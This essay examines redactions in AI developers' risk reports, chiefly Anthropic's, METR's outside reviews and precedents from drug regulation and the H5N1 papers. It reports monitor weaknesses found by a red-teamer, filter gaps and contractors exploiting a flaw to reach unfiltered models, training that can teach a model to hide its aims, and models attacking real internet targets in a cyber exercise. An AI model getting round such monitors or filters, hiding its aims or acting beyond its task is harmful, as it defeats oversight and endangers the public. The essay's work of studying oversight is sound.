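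METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended a larger sample and details of how long each participant had used the model and with what kind of access.

The survey's wording may also have pushed answers downwards. Its title referred to ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's system of safety levels, and staff read in the first line that their answers would be a main input into the decision to rule that tier in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but thought this framing could lead them to understate what the model could do.

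Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if someone had misunderstood the threshold in the other direction and wrongly answered "unlikely", nobody would have asked them to reconsider. Employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

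METR also doubted that employees can judge such things reliably. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of AI's effects on their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had not used a model for long guessed how much better it might perform with improved tools.

The published summary also left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements the survey asked about. A model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones, so the omission made the result look slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct this wording and the count, and wrote an updated review on that assumption. As with the sabotage report, METR (2026) recommends the original review.

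### Agreement on other grounds

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's original report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low, and it would probably have disagreed with that verdict if it had had to rely on the report alone. It still agreed, because its own tests supported the verdict and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

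METR also found some of Anthropic's unpublished information helpful, including examples of the model's mistakes, results on an index of capabilities, and an analysis of how staff used the model. But it still considered outside evidence necessary. Private access let METR see the survey's weaknesses but did not fully make up for them.

In its tables, METR rates each claim separately for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement. For Anthropic's main conclusion on automated research, the entries are "significant issue(s)", "sufficient" and "agree". Quoting only "agree" would make a critical review look like an endorsement. "Sufficient" is also easy to misread, because it comes from the updated review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct the count. The original review treats the miscount as a significant issue.

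Much of the evidence that persuaded METR came from letting people use the model. METR started this review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, by which time Opus 4.6 had been public for months. METR also said of the sabotage report that it would have been less confident if there had not been several weeks of public use without a major incident. A reviewer who had to give an opinion before release would not have this evidence, and collecting it would put the public at risk if the model were dangerous.

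Any careful reader of the public report could have made METR's other main criticism. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. METR's criticism of the answer options, however, relied on the questionnaire that Anthropic had shared privately. Anthropic could publish the questionnaire and a count of the answers to each question, neither of which seems likely to help a competitor or an attacker.

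### What the reviewer has to accept

METR gets this access under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checks each review before METR publishes it. In March METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR told readers about the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review of the section on automated research.

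For both reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR explained that the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted future agreements to let the company redact but not veto publication. Anthropic still had a veto when METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report.

If a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than the full set it commissioned. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked one, and the published reviews are quite critical. METR was also free to say throughout that it was reviewing each report. If it announced a review that never appeared, outsiders could notice the gap, much as they can see a redaction, but only if someone remembered to look for the review.

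A reviewer might also soften its criticism to keep its access, even if the company never asks it to. METR said Anthropic's check did not lead it to change the conclusions or tone of its pilot review. Outsiders can't verify this, but they can compare METR's criticisms with how the models later behave.

The pilot went further than the later reviews in that METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it knew of no reason why test results would be unusually misleading and that it had shared all essential information about the model's dangerous abilities. METR could not publish the answers. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and also let METR contact other staff, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial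 inconsistencies in this very small check.

The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic initially indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its aims. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have learned this from the redacted passages, because Anthropic had not known that its answer was doubtful.

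People without such an agreement may learn less, even if they hold public office. US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). He complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test its search of 141,006 runs covered, and had not said whether it could confirm that the three incidents it found were the only ones. METR can ask similar questions more privately and in more detail, but it depends just as much on the company's willingness to answer.

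### One statement for four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR wrote its own assessment rather than reviewing a company's document. The report covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reproduces METR's announcement, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

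| METR's work | What METR could use | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, unpublished answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Check before publication; Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions and a veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
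| Automated research review, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement with the survey questions and summaries of follow-ups | Redactions and a veto; Anthropic changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Tests of internal models, non-public evidence from four companies | Approval of the non-public evidence METR disclosed; no editorial control |

METR writes its own report, so it chooses the questions and the order of the argument, whereas a reviewer mostly responds to the case the company decided to make. But METR said much less about redactions. In a single statement covering all four companies, METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

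This statement covers materiality but not the other three criteria, so readers can't tell how much each company removed, whether the reasons were good or whether a summary could have replaced the missing text. A company that withheld a great deal gets the same statement as one that withheld almost nothing. METR may have had to accept this to get four competitors to take part, and one general statement is better than none. But the pilot's separate findings on each criterion would be much more useful to someone comparing the companies' openness.

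### An objection from Anthropic's own model

In August 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos 5 as a reviewer. The company gave the model access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether a draft of the new risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. It opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. The review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published.

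Two of the model's three criticisms were about the argument. The first was that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data as a result. The third criticism was about a redaction. Anthropic had removed the entire account of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about whether Claude models behave as intended. The model wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

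Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report anyway, without including the incident.

The conflict of interest makes the model's praise almost worthless as evidence. Anthropic trained the model and wrote its instructions, and the report was partly about whether models like it can be trusted. An outsider also cannot tell whether the model read the most important records in those 24 minutes, or what it would have written with a slightly different prompt.

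Its objection to the redaction deserves more weight, because one would expect any bias to favour withholding the incident. A model biased towards its developer would have no obvious reason to call for the release of an embarrassing incident, and one biased towards making people trust Claude would have even less. But language models can produce criticism on request whether or not it is justified, and Anthropic could publish the complaint with little harm to itself while still withholding the incident.

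An outside reviewer can check this objection because it identifies a specific incident and claims that Anthropic could describe it without the sensitive details. A person with the full text could write a short abstract and ask Anthropic which words in it would cause harm. METR's recommendation in the pilot had a similar purpose, and Anthropic responded by adding a description to the public report.

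### A power the Trust had not used

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and to require the company to brief the Trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust's power to request a review is the closest thing in that policy to a review that management can't prevent.

The Trust did not use this power for the August report. The Next Web listed an outside review first among the things that would settle the report's open questions. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in the Trust's place, he would request a review at least next time. The case for one was fairly strong because the report had corrected an earlier verdict and Anthropic's own model had objected to a redaction.

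METR reviewed parts of the August report under its own voluntary arrangement with Anthropic. But a company can end such an arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, which is when readers would most want a review. If the Trust has requested a review since August, the public may not know, because Anthropic may keep it private.

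## Where the drug and securities precedents fail for hazardous AI information

Regulators wrote their rules on clinical study reports and securities filings mainly to deal with commercial secrets. The rules assume that disclosure would hurt only the company, and that the company can safely explain what it has removed. Neither assumption reliably holds for a passage that could help someone make a weapon or get past an AI model's safeguards.

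### When the worst news is also the most dangerous text

A drug company's trade secrets usually reveal little about how dangerous its drug is. The maker of a safe drug has as much reason as the maker of a harmful one to hide a supplier's price or a laboratory method. The EMA can therefore accept such redactions and still publish nearly everything a safety reviewer needs.

Suppose an AI developer finds that its model can guide a beginner through the hardest step in making a pathogen. This result is the strongest evidence against a low risk rating, and a full description of it could also help an attacker more than anything else in the developer's report.

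Anthropic's reports contain milder examples, in which the redactions are easy to defend but appear next to weaknesses. Its August 2026 report lists ten controls that protect model weights. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers cannot see all of the controls' limits. In the April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that it had not extensively tested whether some kinds of input would make its monitoring more likely to miss harmful actions. It then redacts text, citing public safety.

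This undermines the models of silence by Dye, Jung and Kwon, which assume that an obstacle to disclosure is equally likely whether the news is good or bad. In the earlier contracts example, a quarter of companies could not disclose, and investors valued silence at one third on a scale from 0 to 1.

Now let the scale measure how reassuring a test result is, from 0 for the most alarming to 1 for the most reassuring. All values are equally likely, and a quarter of the results are again too dangerous to publish. This time, however, the chance that a result is too dangerous falls steadily from one half for the worst results to zero for the best. Developers who are free to publish do so if their result is above a threshold t, which must again equal the average value of all the silent developers:

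t = (1/12 + t²/4 + t³/6) ÷ (1/4 + t/2 + t²/4)

The 1/12 and the first 1/4 in the denominator come from developers who cannot publish, and the other terms come from developers who choose not to. The equation simplifies to (1 + t)³ = 2, so t is about 0.26.

| Which results are too dangerous to publish (invented example) | Value of silence to a reader | Average value of the results that are too dangerous |
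|---|---|---|
| A quarter, regardless of the result | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A quarter, more often the worse ones | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Exactly the worst quarter | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The fall from 0.33 to 0.26 is modest, but an independent check also becomes much less useful to an honest developer. If the obstacle to publishing is unrelated to the result, an official who certifies that a developer really cannot publish raises its value from 0.33 to 0.50. If worse results are more often dangerous, the certificate raises it only from 0.26 to 0.33. In the extreme case the certificate makes no difference, because everyone with a better result has already published it, so proving that a redaction was necessary for safety also proves that the result was bad.

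Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the label "intellectual property" to "public safety", because only the second label hints at the result. There is no evidence that Anthropic has chosen labels for this reason, but the incentive makes the two imprecise labels METR found in the Opus 4.6 report more important than they first appear.

A developer can still publish bad news without the dangerous details. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would act against human intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did this even though it acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Some bad news is not hazardous at all. For example, once Anthropic had fixed the problem,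 there was no hazard in disclosing that weapons filters had been off for contractors. Bad news and hazardous details are most closely linked in passages on weapons and security, so readers should be most suspicious of omissions there. A redaction in a passage about the pace of research is more like those in the older commercial cases.

### Harm to people outside the company

If the EMA publishes a passage it should have redacted, the drug company loses money. The company knows what the passage says, can argue for secrecy and can go to court before publication. The EMA can therefore reasonably require the company to prove that disclosure would do specific harm, and publish the text if the company can't.

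Refusing a redaction because the company explained it badly is harder to defend when the people at risk have no part in the argument. A regulator can accept sometimes refusing a redaction that had a good reason behind it if the company only loses some of its lead over a rival. It could not accept such mistakes if a badly written justification table might lead to the release of a method for making a weapon, because nobody could recall the method or properly compensate the victims.

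An AI developer's incentives also differ from a drug company's. A drug company bears the losses from excessive disclosure itself, so regulators can expect it to ask for too much secrecy. An AI developer loses money if a rival copies its training method, but bears only a small part of the harm if someone uses its report to make a weapon. It may therefore redact too much about training and too little about hazards. METR's four criteria cover only text that the developer removed, so a reviewer of a hazardous report also needs to ask whether the developer should have removed more.

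However, secrecy can also hurt outsiders. If a common type of filter has a serious flaw, other developers who use it and customers who rely on it need to know. The harm a dangerous disclosure would do to third parties therefore does not by itself justify secrecy. Someone has to compare the two risks, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

### Secrets that may never go stale

SEC orders expire, and the EMA's redactions for blinded trials are temporary. But a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could work just as well in 30 years. It might become easier to use as laboratory equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the techniques, so a fixed expiry date could release the information when it is more dangerous than it is now.

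An alternative is to tie publication to an event. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that could be misused. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) suggested that it may be appropriate to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures are effective and widely available. This resembles the EMA's rule for blinded trials, except that nobody knows whether or when such countermeasures will exist.

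Some AI hazards suit this approach better than biological ones because a developer can fix its own software. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors Anthropic's models inside the company, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic could reconsider the related redactions after each fix, though a method that no longer works on its system might still work on another developer's. The approach is especially difficult to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot make every user install a fix.

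### Explanations that give away the secret

If a public AI report explained each redaction in as much detail as the EMA's justification table, it could direct attackers to the most useful idea. This is a good argument for letting Anthropic give brief, general reasons, as its own policy allows.

The position of a redaction can reveal too much even without an explanation. Suppose a developer tests its model on ten steps in making a weapon, publishes nine results that show no useful help, and redacts the result for step six. Readers can guess that the model helps with step six. Anthropic's treatment of threat variant 7 has a weaker form of the same problem, because the company explains why the other seven variants are unlikely or difficult.

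The developer could instead redact all ten results and say that the model gave substantial help on one step. An attacker would not know which step, but readers would still know about the unfavorable result. Readers would, however, lose nine results that were harmless on their own. Anthropic's notice about its ten security controls is a similar compromise, since readers know how many have undisclosed caveats but not which ones. They cannot tell from the number alone whether the caveats are serious.

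A simpler answer is to follow the EMA, which does not publish the completed justification tables. An AI developer could send a full explanation of a redaction to a reviewer who sees the full text, and publish a short one. The risk of revealing a hazard limits what the developer can tell the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the explanation from the reviewer.

### Who can refuse

The EMA's disclosure policy works partly because a drug company writes its report for a regulator that can refuse to approve the drug. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may do next. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the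 risk.

Public bodies have some access, but none has all the powers that drug regulators have. California receives only summaries, while the EU's AI Office gets full model reports from companies that signed the safety chapter of the European code. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand documents, test a model, ask a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses. However, the company does not need approval before it releases the model.

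The European code also requires a report only by the time a model goes on the market. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it does not plan to release and which Zvi describes as probably the best model in the world. If a model never goes on the market, the AI Office may not get a report on it, even if the developer uses it to build the next model. Drug companies can't give an unapproved drug to large numbers of people just because they aren't selling it.

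A public body can sometimes hold evidence that the developer lacks. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cyberattack exercise 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. The institute could therefore check part of Anthropic's account against its own records, which METR cannot do by reading an unredacted report. But the institute tests models by agreement and cannot stop a company from releasing one.

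Elected officials can request information by letter, but a letter does not compel an answer. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar and other members of Congress called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide requested information about its security incidents "deeply concerning". They pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident, and asked Anthropic to commit to one of similar depth.

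None of this rules out giving an AI regulator the power to refuse approval. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties, probably through government regulation, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Researchers who have compared AI with drugs disagree about how far to go. Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on the FDA's example. It recommends that regulators examine important safety evidence themselves and that developers bear the burden of showing that their models are safe.

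Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many different organisations build and use it. A drug has a fixed composition, dose and intended use, but a developer can change what a model can do by giving it new tools. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they think better tests and experience with other rules could solve some of these problems.

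An agency needs the underlying evidence whether or not it can refuse approval, so the difficulty of defining the product is not a good reason to deny the agency access. But an agency that could not refuse approval would have less protection against a developer that leaves the most damaging evidence out of its report.

### Tests and models that keep changing

The analysts who rechecked drug trials could rely on protocols fixed in advance and on the standard structure of study reports. AI developers change their tests, their definitions of danger and the layout of their reports much more freely.

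In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research to clarify that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Zvi objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, although a model might help in other ways. He also expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A drug company that replaced its trial's main outcome after seeing the results would also arouse suspicion, even if the new outcome were better.

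Reports can also differ in scope. The April report on Mythos Preview covers six ways a model might cause serious harm by acting on its own. The August report covers eight, adding harm inside other AI developers and major governments. Anthropic left out risks from external use in April because only a few customers had access to Mythos Preview. A reader who missed this difference would wrongly compare the two overall verdicts as if they covered the same risks.

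Some of the change is unavoidable. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had reached this point by August. In 2024 the company admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with others it considered stronger. Keeping the old tests would have made the results easier to compare but less useful.

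The drug rules offer a good way to handle this, because a company may change a protocol but normally can't redact the change or the reasons for it. Anthropic already publishes dated changes to its policy, and its reports must discuss important changes to its safeguards. It could also promise never to redact the fact that it replaced a test or moved a threshold, or when it did so, even though the questions in a weapons test may need to stay secret.

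A harder problem is that disputes over drug disclosure are slow. Roche and the Cochrane reviewers argued for four years about the oseltamivir reports, and Seife's case against the FDA took even longer. The drugs in both cases remained on the market, so the answers still mattered to patients. But Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months. The EMA's redaction review can take 84 days, and if an AI report's review took that long, the next report might be out before it finished.

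Even cooperative reviews can fall behind. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for its first pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finished the report 67 days later. METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, a month after Anthropic reported on the more capable Mythos Preview.

Old reports still matter because developers reuse their arguments, so a mistake in one report can affect the next. Anthropic cited the record of its earlier models as evidence about Mythos Preview, though it gave this record less weight than before because the new model was much more capable. A standing agreement with reviewers also avoids years of requests. When Anthropic commissions a full external review under its policy, it must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. This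 is fast enough to be useful if the company commissions the review.

Developers also withhold some text partly to keep it out of future models' training data, as Anthropic confirms in its April report. This is a reason to keep the text off the public internet, but not to keep it from a reviewer who can store it securely.

### The bird flu papers

A dispute over two scientific papers in 2011 and 2012 is a closer precedent than any drug report. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for influenza in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish them.

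Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board's members spent five and a half weeks on the question, including more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but not the full methods and data, and they made the recommendation public on 20 December. The recommendation, as quoted in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, was that the papers leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments".

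The board had never recommended such a redaction before. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and advised open publication. The H5N1 conclusion was important because scientists had not known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals. The board wanted health officials to have this warning without giving others the instructions. Its chair, Paul Keim, defended the decision in *The NSABB Recommendations*, writing that the board had judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits of the research.

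Science and Nature agreed in principle to redact the papers, but only if the US government found a way to give the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. No such system existed. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting on the papers in February 2012 concluded that selective sharing was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The WHO advised publishing both papers in full.

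The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's main reasons. The revised papers did not seem to provide information that someone could soon use to cause harm, and they could help officials look for dangerous mutations in birds and other animals. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

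New evidence had made the work look less dangerous. One author explained that the modified virus spread through the air between ferrets, but killed them only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. This suggests a problem with publishing an alarming conclusion while redacting the methods and data, because readers may need those details to see that the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. The board had also received unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing, so outsiders could not fully check its reasons for changing its mind.

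The six members in the minority had read the same papers and thought Fouchier's would still help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations. In a later draft report, the board acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, announced on 20 April that the government would accept publication in full.

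The board judged different versions with different evidence each time, so its reversal does not show that the first recommendation was wrong. It also does not show that selective sharing is impossible, because the government had about four months to invent a system that would decide who qualified, protect the text and work across many countries. In March the board heard that officials were still looking for one. It noted that many of the difficulties were legal and urged the government to solve them quickly, because it expected that some future research really would be too dangerous to publish. Its draft report that November left the design of a system to further discussion.

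AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because a handful of reviewers with the full text can assess the claims in a risk report, whereas the full bird flu papers would have been most useful to the many scientists and officials worldwide who track influenza. METR's reviews show that this is feasible. But the 12-to-6 vote is a good reason to appoint more than one reviewer, since qualified people can disagree about whether the same text is dangerous.

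The bird flu case is less helpful for dealing with self-interested redactions. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and the outside board that asked them to remove text had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. An AI developer proposes the redactions to its own risk report, decides whether to accept them, and may benefit commercially from the result.

Its draft report offers a test that could help separate real hazards from commercial secrets. The board looked for research that could cause substantial harm in the near term, that lacked adequate countermeasures, and that someone could misuse with little further information or expertise. A working way around a model's weapons filters might meet all these conditions until the developer fixed it. The estimate of computing power that Anthropic redacted from its 2025 pilot report would not obviously meet any of them. Anthropic could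 still have a good commercial reason to withhold the estimate, but it would have to defend the redaction on that ground.

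## How to test a claim in a redacted AI risk report

An outside critic can't make an AI developer restore a redacted passage, but can test the claims in a risk report one at a time. The analysts who rechecked drug trials began by listing every study that should exist, and the procedure below applies the same idea to risk reports, whose evidence may stay hidden.

1. Write down the exact claim, its date and the version of any threshold it uses.
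2. List the evidence that the claim needs, and mark each item public, redacted, seen by a full-text reviewer, or absent.
3. Ask whether the claim stands if every redacted item counts for nothing.
4. Look for evidence from outside the company.
5. Put specific questions to the developer, a reviewer or a public body.
6. Give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The public and outside evidence is enough without the redacted items |
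| Unsupported | The developer has shown its evidence, and it is too weak for the claim |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence conflicts with the claim, or the developer has withdrawn it |
| Cannot be checked | The answer depends on evidence that is redacted or absent |

A claim judged "unsupported" or "cannot be checked" may still be true, and the verdict can change as the critic works through the steps. For example, a critic who had read only the February 2026 report should have called Anthropic's claim about automated research unsupported. The outside evidence that persuaded METR changes that verdict to "supported", although Anthropic's own argument for the claim is still weak.

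### Writing down the claim

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The first rating covers individuals or small groups with limited resources. The second covers better-resourced attackers, such as teams with expert help, who might cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. The gap in the filters changed the rating for known weapons, so that rating is the main claim to test here.

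A critic should also check which risk a rating measures, because Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A low rating for added risk might only mean that another developer's model is just as dangerous. Anthropic also generally uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher bar than California's law sets. The ratings are vague, and Zvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

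The version of the threshold matters most for new weapons, because Anthropic reworded that threshold in May 2026. The older wording covered a model that could "significantly help" attackers obtain and use such weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documentation. The Next Web reports that the new wording covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model that saves a team of experts several months of work might meet the older wording but not the new one.

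Anthropic said in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, meaning a real increase in what they can do, but that the models do not meet the new threshold. That comes close to saying that they would have met the old one. A statement that a model has not crossed the threshold means less after May than it did before, even if, as the company could argue, the old wording was too vague or the new wording describes the real danger better. Anthropic did make the change easy to find by putting a section on it near the front of the August report.

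### Listing the evidence

The list should start from what is needed to support the claim, because a list based on what the developer chose to discuss will have no entries under "absent".

| Evidence for the February rating of known weapons | Status |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the filters, the bug bounty programme and the vetting of exempt users | Public, in Anthropic's words |
| Reasons why seven of eight ways round the safeguards are rare, unlikely or difficult | Public |
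| Threat variant 7 | Redacted |
| One section on safeguards | Redacted |
| An appendix on an unnamed subject | Redacted; may or may not be relevant |
| An outside reviewer's opinion of the weapons chapter | Absent |
| A complete list of people who could use the models without filters | Absent, though the published list looked complete |

Nothing here belongs in the category "seen by a full-text reviewer", because METR's review of the February report covered automated research. Readers can give some weight to a redacted item that a reviewer has read if the reviewer explains what kind of evidence it is and how much depended on it. METR did this for the redacted estimate of computing power in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report.

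The next step is to give the redacted items no weight. This tests the public argument without assuming that the missing text is unfavourable. Readers who accept everything Anthropic wrote about the seven published variants still have no argument about the redacted variant 7, which could carry more risk than the other seven together. A careful critic in February should therefore have concluded that the "very low" rating could not be checked.

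Published numbers allow a slightly better test of the claim about new weapons. According to Zvi's account of the August estimates, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is ten times higher at both ends and would be consistent with about ten such groups.

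The arithmetic is therefore consistent, but the inputs may still be wrong. Zvi considers several of them too low, especially the chance of use or accidental release. Doubling all three inputs would multiply the result by eight.

### A gap with no redaction over it

In August, Anthropic disclosed a filter gap that had given about 50,000 contractors unfiltered access for eleven months, over roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched the filters off. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even an attacker with limited resources.

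Anthropic had not noticed that it left out contractors, so no redaction marked the gap. In February, a reader would have found a redaction in the list of exempt users, but it concerned a different and much smaller group. The number of omitted contractors was five times the largest figure on that list.

The list of evidence gave a critic a better chance of finding the problem. Filters can stop only the requests that pass through them, so supporting the claim required listing every route to the models and saying whether the filters covered it. It was publicly known that AI companies pay contractors to rate their models' answers, so an outsider could have asked whether the filters ran on that work.

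Anthropic might have said yes in good faith. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording their alerts, so the log would have been empty even if someone had asked for something dangerous. A better question would have been when someone last tested the filters on the contractors' platforms.

An outside tip revealed another problem on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company wrote that the filter gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", so its corrected list may also be incomplete.

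### What the transcript review can show

Anthropic then tried to find out whether anyone had exploited the missing filters. Its model Claude Sonnet 5 searched what people had written during those months for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix its weaknesses, and 62 had neither explanation.

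Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The sample of red-teaming transcripts is a weak point. Anthropic says in a footnote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's transcripts would have been in the group that staff only sampled. If 5 of the 378 transcripts came from an attacker, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, they had about a two in three chance of missing all five.

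The argument from short conversations also has a gap. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic recognises this danger elsewhere, explaining in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* that it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because work on a biological weapon may look harmless one request at a time. Zvi raises the opposite possibility, that a single exchange could be enough for someone held back by one problem.

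Readers also need to know how much harmful content the search failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this from the red-teaming exercises, because it knows which conversations were deliberate attempts and can count the ones that Sonnet 5 missed.

None of this is evidence that anyone misused the models. Most contractors were presumably doing ordinary paid work, and very few people want to build such weapons. But Anthropic's conclusion covers 133 million exchanges, and staff read only 92 transcripts.

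### Evidence from outside the company

Outside evidence often bears on only part of a claim. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argued that AI models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. If that is right, a low risk rating depends heavily on the filters, and a gap in them matters more. But the paper covered older models, and evidence of what a model can do doesn't show how often a filter stops it.

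The UK's AI Security Institute has more direct evidence. Zvi concludes from the August report that the institute is much more successful at finding new ways past Anthropic's filters than the company's other methods, including its bug bounty programme. This weakens any argument that the filters must be strong because bounty hunters have found few problems. It does not show how many attackers could match the institute's skill.

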